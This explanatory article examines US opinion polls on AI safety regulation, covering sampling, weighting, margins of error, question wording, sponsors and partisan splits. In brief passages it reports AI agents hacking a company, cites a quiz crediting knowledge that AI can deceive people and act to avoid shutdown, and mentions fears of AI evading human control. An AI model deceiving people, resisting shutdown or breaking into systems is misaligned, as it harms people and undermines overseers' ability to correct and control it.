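# What polls show about public support for AI safety regulation

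## How a poll on AI rules is made and who pays for it

Polls on government rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually find large majorities in favour. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of American adults told the polling company Gallup in 2025 that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows AI development. Pollsters have published dozens of such results since spring 2023, most of them American. Some pollsters worked for universities or news organisations, and others for groups that want stricter rules or fewer rules. The reliability of a figure like 80% depends on how the pollster found the respondents, how the question was worded, and who chose the wording.

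### Finding the respondents

Most of these polls take place online, and pollsters recruit people for them in two ways. A probability-based panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling, usually from home addresses. Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its American Trends Panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses and asking people there to take surveys regularly, so nearly every US adult has a chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, perhaps through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. The pollster draws a sample from that pool and adjusts it to resemble the population.

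Random recruitment is expensive, and few studies of AI opinion use it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the methods of 112 studies from 2014 to 2023. It found that 18% used probability samples, while 43% used online volunteers with no quotas or adjustments.

In 2021 Pew Research Center tested the accuracy of six online samples of about 5,000 adults each, three from probability-based panels and three opt-in. It gave them all the same questionnaire and compared the answers with government data on 28 matters such as voting and health. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based ones by 2.6, Pew reported in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points. Pew traced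 much of the error to "bogus respondents" who answer yes whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of people said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1–2% in the probability-based panels. In a poll on regulation, such respondents probably inflate support, since they would also say yes to a safety rule.

Few of the people whom pollsters approach at random take part. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, reported a response rate of 7.4% for its July 2026 poll. About 25% of the households it approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the members it then invited completed the survey. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both probability-based and opt-in surveys, put the usual range at 1.6 to 3.4%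 and doubt that the people who respond resemble those who don't. All 81 probability-based polls in one analysis of the last two months before the 2020 presidential election overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Enns and Marshall also object to Pew's test, because two of its three opt-in samples drew on marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources, and all three relied on simple quotas.

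That objection may well hold for YouGov, a commercial pollster with its own opt-in panel. Rivers (2016) reported in *Pew Research*, written for YouGov's website, that the firm had outperformed its competitors in an earlier Pew test of nine opt-in samples. The objection is weaker for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI. AIPI got the respondents for its June 2026 poll from Cint Exchange, a marketplace of the kind Enns and Marshall distrust. AIPI gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks. But Pew tried trap questions and two other screens on 11,114 people from a Cint marketplace, and reported the results in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*.

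AI may become another source of bad data. Blakely (2025), in *AI bots 'can pass as humans in online political surveys'*, described work by political scientist Sean Westwood, whose bots answered surveys like careful people. A later study found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data, though Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that two of its authors work for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents.

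### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight it, counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. AIPI weights by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only the traits it uses, and it can make the sample less representative on others. Enns and Marshall give the example of less educated people who answer polls because they follow politics. Counting them more heavily corrects the sample's education levels but makes the sample seem more interested in politics than the country is.

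Weighting also widens the margin of error, the range within which chance in sampling should keep a result, usually 19 times out of 20. The simple formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The multiplier 1.96 sets the 19-in-20 standard. Pollsters normally put p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. For the 1,007 likely voters in AIPI's June 2026 poll, √(0.25/1,007) is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or ±3.1 points.

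Yet the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the margin as ±4.2, which is larger than the simple margin because the poll is weighted. When some people count for much more than others, a few of them can swing the result, so the sample behaves like a smaller one. A margin of ±4.2 is what the simple formula gives for about 545 people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) sets out the usual correction. The pollster divides the standard deviation of the weights by their mean, squares the result and adds 1 to get the "design effect", then multiplies the simple margin by the square root of the design effect. AIPI's figures imply a design effect of about 1.85. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its poll of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, which raises the margin from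 ±2.7 to ±3.5.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults in 2025 with a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, weighted the sample, but this margin is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people with no allowance for weighting. With Annenberg's design effect, it would be about ±2.8 points. FLI's margin therefore looks better than that of AIPI's poll partly because it leaves out the effect of weighting.

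The formula for the margin of sampling error assumes random selection, which opt-in polls do not use. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) states that the margin does not apply to them. Since 2015, AAPOR's code has let pollsters report some measure of precision for opt-in samples if they state their assumptions. The main assumption is that weighting has removed every difference between the people who signed up and those who did not, and pollsters rarely test it.

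Pollsters publish toplines, which are the overall results with the question wording, and crosstabs, which split them by group. Results by party are less precise than overall results because each group is smaller than the full sample. In June 2026, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults, with an overall margin of error of ±2.8 percentage points. The margin was ±4.1 for Democrats, ±4.6 for Republicans and ±6.5 for the 456 independents and others. AIPI's poll had about 339 Republicans and a similar number of Democrats. If weighting inflates those groups' margins as much as the overall one, each is about ±7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap between the parties only if the gap is at least about 10 points (closer to 7 where support is around 85%).

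A poll's margin of error does not cover the effects of question wording. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that covers every source of error, not just sampling, but this is not yet standard practice. Wording can shift results by far more than sampling error does. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Pollsters can measure such effects with a split-sample test, which randomly assigns respondents different wordings of the same question.

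### What the form of the question does

In the simplest form, pollsters ask whether people support or oppose a proposal. Because respondents have no alternative to weigh it against, their answers depend heavily on what the pollster tells them first. AIPI usually adds a sentence of argument from each side. Bryson Gillette gave FLI's respondents a long description of "Superhuman AI", including the "extreme risks" that critics see and the "enormous benefits" that proponents expect, before asking for their views. Such answers can be sincere, but respondents give them just after reading a briefing, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that later reports tend to quote the percentages without it.

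Agree-or-disagree statements have a worse reputation because some people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and Pew Research Center finds it strongest among the less educated and less informed. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes the same problem in research on conspiracy theories. AIPI used the format for three statements about keeping AI under human control, which drew 82–86% agreement, more than any policy question it asked in another form. Some of that agreement may be real enthusiasm. One of the three, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), says both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, so people who accept only one of those claims have no good answer.

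Pew prefers forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated positions. This removes the tendency to say yes, but the result then depends on the alternative offered. One AIPI item offers a choice between safety requirements that would, among other things, stop people using AI to create bioweapons, and "no regulation", with no argument for the latter. AIPI says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but this item doesn't seem to fit that description. Gallup's question is fairer because each option has a drawback, either slower development or fewer safety rules. People answering on a screen also tend to choose options near the top of a list, so careful pollsters rotate the order.

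When a poll has no "not sure" option, people with no opinion tend to give one anyway. The pollster Ipsos once found that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician it had made up. Dreksler and colleagues found a "don't know" option in only 11% of survey questions about AI, though AIPI, Gallup and Bryson Gillette all offer one. A middle option can draw even more people. In June 2026, 37% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited. That same month, AIPI labelled its midpoint "totally neutral" and only 19% of likely voters chose it. A headline that reports only the two ends doesn't show whether the people in the middle were torn or neutral.

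### Who pays

A sponsor can influence a poll without changing who is surveyed, by choosing the topic, approving the wording, or leaving unwelcome results unpublished. Most research on such effects concerns medicine, where industry-funded studies tend to reach pro-industry conclusions, but Dreksler and colleagues advise readers of AI surveys to consider that sponsors may have a similar influence there.

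Pew, AP-NORC and the universities have the least stake in the results. Pew's main funder is its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts (Pew Research Center, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*). The Associated Press and NORC pay for AP-NORC's own polls. Gallup conducts its surveys on AI rules with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded in 2021 to strengthen America's position in technological competition, above all with China. The partners ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026 (Gallup, *SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). SCSP wants the United States to lead in AI, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate public demand for rules that slow AI down.

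AIPI has been open about its motive. In its 2023 launch statement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill the role. It also announced plans to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and said its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. An organisation with that mission may still measure opinion honestly, but its questions deserve a close reading. AIPI named no donors in that statement or in its June 2026 report.

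FLI is older and richer. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's report on FLI's survey, describes interviews "via SMS and panel" with randomly selected respondents. It doesn't identify the panel or describe how its members joined, so readers cannot tell whether the sample was probability-based.

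YouGov runs both independent and commissioned polls. It publishes polls under its own name, such as YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and with media partners, such as The Economist/YouGov (2026). It also fields questions for paying clients, including AIPI's first poll, of 1,001 voters in July 2023. The label "YouGov poll" therefore identifies the panel but not who wrote the questions. In 2023 AIPI also paid YouGov to repeat some of AIPI's questions word for word, and AIPI cites the results, which were close to its own, in its favour. This is decent evidence that AIPI's panel answers much as YouGov's does, but it doesn't show that the wording was fair, because both polls used the same wording.

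Business groups commission polls too. Both they and safety campaigners did so for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Researchers aligned with a political party also run message tests, surveys that measure which arguments persuade voters rather than what voters already think.

Some newsrooms set minimum standards for the polls they report. Before reporting a poll, ABC News requires the sponsor's name, the full questionnaire and the complete results, and in nearly all cases it also requires a probability-based sample. AIPI's June 2026 poll meets the disclosure rules, since every question and party breakdown is public, but it does not meet the sampling rule.

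## What independent pollsters find, overall and by party

Gallup surveyed people with SCSP in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, compared with 79% of both Republicans and independents.

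The majority is large, but what people were choosing is less clear. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, although Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Some respondents may have been thinking of privacy law, and others of safety rules they wrongly believed were in force. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so people who only want companies to protect their bank details gave the same answer as people who fear that AI will escape human control. The 80% is good evidence that most Americans would not give up safeguards for speed, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular bill because Gallup tested no specific rule.

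The same article contains an even larger figure, 97%, for people who agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Vigers and Lall do not explain how they calculated it. When Gallup asked in the next question who should make the rules, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% said each company should be allowed to make its own. Those shares add up to 123%, so people could evidently pick more than one answer, and the 97% is probably everyone who picked at least one. If so, it includes people who would let each company write its own rules, which is close to having no regulation. The 54% is the better measure of support for government regulation in this survey.

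In the same survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Gallup's summary of its June 2026 survey has no new figure for the question about keeping rules, but Gallup reported that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about AI's effect on jobs and the economy had fallen.

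### The public and AI experts

Such results may arise because people fear a technology they don't understand. Pew Research Center has some evidence on this from 2024, when it asked 5,410 adults from its panel and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. To find the experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics. They then looked up email addresses for those living in the United States and asked them to confirm that they worked on AI.

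Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of AI experts as a whole, so the results describe only the people who replied. Choosing experts from a different list of conferences might well have produced different figures. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

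The experts were much more positive about AI than the public. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a 2025 chapter by McClain and colleagues, reports that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, against 11% of the public. Only 25% of experts were very worried about AI eliminating jobs, against 56% of the public. But the two groups gave similar answers when Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that it would not go far enough, while 21% of the public worried more that it would go too far. Worry about too little regulation was more common among Democrats (64%) than Republicans (55%), with independents who lean towards a party counted with that party.

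Ignorance of AI can't fully explain the worry, since people who work on AI and expect to benefit from it are worried too. But an expert worried about biased hiring software and a cashier worried about losing a job could both say "not far enough" and want quite different laws.

Secondhand reports can also misstate what Pew asked. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) presents the 58% and 21% as judgments of what the government had already done, but Pew had asked what people feared it would do.

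### The polls of 2026

Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The "too little" share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive", 43% said too little.

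Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people. The overall figure rose to 68%, with Democrats at 80% and Republicans at 58%. The rise was 2.5 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so chance could easily explain it.

The figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg reported 72% in its spring release, above the national average, but 61% in its August report on the same interviews, apparently because it had added people who named no party to the group. Even with them, the group had only 162 people, which gives a margin of error of about ±10 points with Annenberg's design effect.

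A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm on 15–18 May 2026, asked what AI regulation should prioritize. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation, with a margin of error of ±3 points. Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) differed little in their support for putting the public interest first. This is a weaker test of support than Gallup's, because few people will oppose "the public interest" and the question doesn't say what they would give up by choosing it.

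In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

The same two polls show the risk of reading much into results for smaller groups. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful pace. In May, they were much less likely to put the public interest first (66% against 88%). The questions differ, but a sample of 1,002 voters also contains few people under 30. In Annenberg's summer survey, under-30s were the age group most likely to say "too little".

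Quinnipiac University came closest to naming an actual policy. It polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, and asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% in support and 9% opposed. With so few people opposed, the parties can differ only so much. If every opponent were a Republican, and Republicans made up only a quarter of adults, 36% of Republicans would be opposed.

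Quinnipiac also found that 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails", but the word is so agreeable that the figure adds little. As in Gallup's survey, people supported safety but also wanted the US to lead in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, notes that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Bloomberg adds that these figures don't show how people would rank safety against staying ahead.

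AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults at almost the same time, on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The "too fast" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar answers across parties.

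Both September polls followed a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The news does not seem to have inflated the results on the speed of AI. AP-NORC's 64% is practically the same as the 63% of adults who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Early in the year, Fox News also found 6 in 10 voters saying that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Demand for regulation may have grown a little by October. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. More regulation is favored by 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Navigator is aligned with progressives and publishes messaging advice, so it is not a neutral source, but its figures are no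 higher than those in the other polls.

The University of Southern California (USC) polled 2,980 adults the same month and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The share was 86% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 68% among Republicans. The overall figure is eight points above Annenberg's summer figure, but the difference may not be a real rise, because USC used a different panel and asked about unpopular data centres in the same survey.

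In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters published on 7 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

### Doubt that the government can do it

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts said they had "not too much" confidence or none. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026, puts the public figure at 67%.

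That five-point rise combines larger shifts in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, and the simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The parties also diverged on whether US companies would develop AI responsibly. About 60% of each party doubted it in 2024. By 2026 that share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans, perhaps because voters had come to associate the industry with Trump.

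Other pollsters find about as much doubt. Fox News found in early 2026 that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Two-thirds of Americans in a CBS News poll doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Democrats and independents mostly shared that doubt, while Republicans were divided, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

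The level depends on the question's wording. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports a milder result for a question about trusting "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, with 44% having a lot or some trust and 47% having little or none.

None of these questions distinguishes doubt that officials can regulate AI competently, which is a reason to want less regulation, from doubt that they will try, which is a reason to demand more. The second doubt was probably more common among Democrats in 2026, since 80% of them also told Annenberg that the government had done too little. The first may have mattered more among Republicans in 2024, but Pew did not ask for reasons.

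This doubt seems to affect whom people want in charge. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. Navigator also found that people most trust independent experts, from outside government and industry, to regulate AI. Quinnipiac's question specified "independent" standards, and that word may account for some of its 86%. A bill that used outside testers would probably poll better than one that gave the same job to a federal agency.

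### Where the parties part

Majorities of both parties favoured more regulation or more caution in every poll above that gives a party breakdown. The gap between the parties ranges from 6 to 22 points in the table, which omits the earlier of Annenberg's two surveys.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
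| Keep rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | Pew, 2024 | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government is doing too little | USC, October 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Support stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
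| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Republicans and Democrats differed little when asked what they value or fear (chance alone could account for the six-point gap in the Fox News poll). They differed more when asked how things were going under Trump, or whether rules should be stricter. A Republican who says the government has done "too little" is criticising a Republican administration, and some will be reluctant to do that. Other answers in Annenberg's summer survey fit this reading. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the government had done about the right amount to regulate AI (31% against 12%), but about equally likely to say it had done too much (9% against 8%).

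Party loyalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Republicans were also less worried than Democrats about weak regulation in 2024, when Biden was president and they had a partisan reason to complain. They may want somewhat less regulation in general, including of AI. Repeating Pew's 2024 question under Trump would help show how much of the present gap is due to loyalty.

Democrats and Republicans differ on some subjects. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party prioritised human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but that the parties diverged on minimising environmental harm and on competition with other countries. They also differ on data centres. In the summer, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told Annenberg that they opposed new ones in their area.

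The parties differ most clearly on foreign policy. In the Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Gallup offered more choices in its question about how to develop AI and found a less stark division. Working with a broad coalition of allies was favored by 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

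Competition with China sharpens the disagreement. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters in particular prioritised keeping the lead.

AI is still less partisan than most issues. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

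Neither party has yet gained much from the issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published after the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when AP-NORC asked adults in September which party would do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

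## How support changes with the measure and the wording

On 3 April, soon after FLI published its open letter on pausing AI, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It asked them whether they supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. This looks like a leading question, because it gave respondents a reason to support the pause and none to oppose it.

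YouGov then ran a split-sample test, in which the wording made almost no difference. Support was 58% among people who got no background, 61% among those who read about the signatories, and 60% among those who read a case for and a case against. But the version with 61% support used much the same wording as the first poll, where support was 69%. With 20,810 respondents, sampling error is under one point, so something else had probably changed, perhaps the mix of people answering or the amount of news about the letter. If support can differ by eight points with nearly the same wording, gaps of that size between two polls don't mean much.

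Later in April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 people from the online pool Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate national opinion. The question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. It suggests that its more neutral wording lowered support. That is doubtful, because adding the opposing case in YouGov's test lowered support by only a point. The neutral option and the different panel may matter just as much.

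The table adds three results from *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected that year's polls. "Neither" covers all remaining respondents.

| Question about a pause, 2023 | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, citing 1,000 leaders | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov test, no background | 58% | 23% | 19% |
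| YouGov test, case for | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov test, both cases | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Rethink Priorities, both cases | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| YouGov, another poll on six months | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| YouGov, a further poll on six months | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, "legally enforced" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

Two YouGov polls found 56% and 80% support for a six-month pause. The poll with 80% counted almost nobody as unsure. Leaving the unsure out of the other poll raises its 56% to 74% (56 ÷ 76), so most of the gap comes from how the polls treated people without an opinion. Across all eight results, supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one or more, but the exact level of support is not consistent.

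Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was complicated and new to most people, so questions like these might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people form on the spot. Its own poll found 70% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21% against. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier, in January 2023, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. The 15-point gap in support gives some reason to worry about pseudo-opinions, though AI news between the two polls may explain part of it.

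The two polls differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% said it would, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents did not have settled views.

Support also depends on the measure proposed. This is clearest within a single survey, where the respondents and date are the same. The AI Policy Institute's first poll, in July 2023, found that 76% favoured requiring AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin, 65% wanted developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 64% backed a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits. Only about half wanted a legally enforced pause, and 25% opposed it, compared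 with 11% who opposed requiring proof of safety. Voters evidently distinguished between regulating AI and pausing it, even if many had thought little about either.

### What a middle option does

In 2023 AIPI and YouGov also asked voters whether "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or develop and deploy it more quickly. According to AI Impacts, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose going faster. On another question, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose to speed up. The second wording is easier to accept because a person content with the current pace could call that pace slow and deliberate, but could hardly ask for it to "slow down".

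Neither question let people choose the current pace. A poll by the company Public First did, and 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow AI down and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In AIPI's question, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose speeding up, so support for acceleration was almost the same in both polls, but support for slowing down was 39 points lower in Public First's. The polls had different sponsors and samples, so the close match between the figures is partly luck. Still, many of the 72% were probably fairly comfortable with the pace of AI and picked "slow down" because the only alternative was to speed up.

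By 2026, offering a middle option no longer reduced the share who said AI was moving too fast by as much. Pew and AP-NORC both offered one, and nearly two-thirds still chose "too fast". In Pew's February survey, 19% chose "about the right pace", 2% chose "too slowly" and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", which leaves almost nobody unsure (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew's "not sure" option seems to have drawn people from the other two answers and hardly any from "too quickly".

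Opinion has probably hardened since 2023, but the questions also changed. Some people will say AI development is "too fast" without wanting anyone to act on it, so they may not support a policy worded as "we should slow down."

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published in September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They held this view even though most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

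### Superhuman AI, after a briefing

FLI's survey, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, asked about systems that did not yet exist, so respondents first read descriptions of them. Bryson Gillette described "Expert-level AI", which would perform as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The second description listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They then judged whether particular benefits, such as ending disease, and particular risks, such as human extinction, were good reasons to build superhuman AI or not to build it.

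Sixty-four percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never built or built only once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, the shares were 57% and 17%.

The 64% combines two positions with different consequences for policy. Thirty percent said superhuman AI should never be developed. The other 34% set a condition that a good enough safety test would in principle meet. A campaigner who cites the 64% as opposition to superintelligence is therefore including people who would accept it if that condition were met.

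The survey also asked about several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, so more than a third must have supported both. Those answers are compatible, since a person can want a pause now and strict rules afterwards. The answers from people who work on AI or machine learning are harder to reconcile. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both. The group is small, but its answers fit acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which may also have raised the totals for regulation and the pause.

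Bryson Gillette found more caution among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI never built or built only once safe, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Both are reasons to be afraid, so the score partly measured worry, and the gap is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that ignorance drives the demand for safety.

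### Regulation, a ban or nothing

FLI's respondents could support every policy, but in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research showed that such systems would be safe. Likely voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

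AIPI reads the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. This reading also suggests caution about FLI's figure for an immediate pause. Both proposals would delay development until someone proves it is safe, and both drew a little under two-thirds support when strict rules were not offered as the alternative. If FLI had asked people to choose between the pause and heavy regulation, the pause might well have lost.

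The same AIPI poll contains an even sharper contrast. Although 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, only 21% chose a ban with a similar condition over standards. Part of the 61-point difference comes from the agree-or-disagree format, and part comes from the questionnaire's wording, which described the standards as including guardrails to prevent AI from "evading human control". Voters could reasonably think that the standards would give them the control they wanted without a ban. The wording presupposed that standards could do this, but whether any actual standard could is a technical question.

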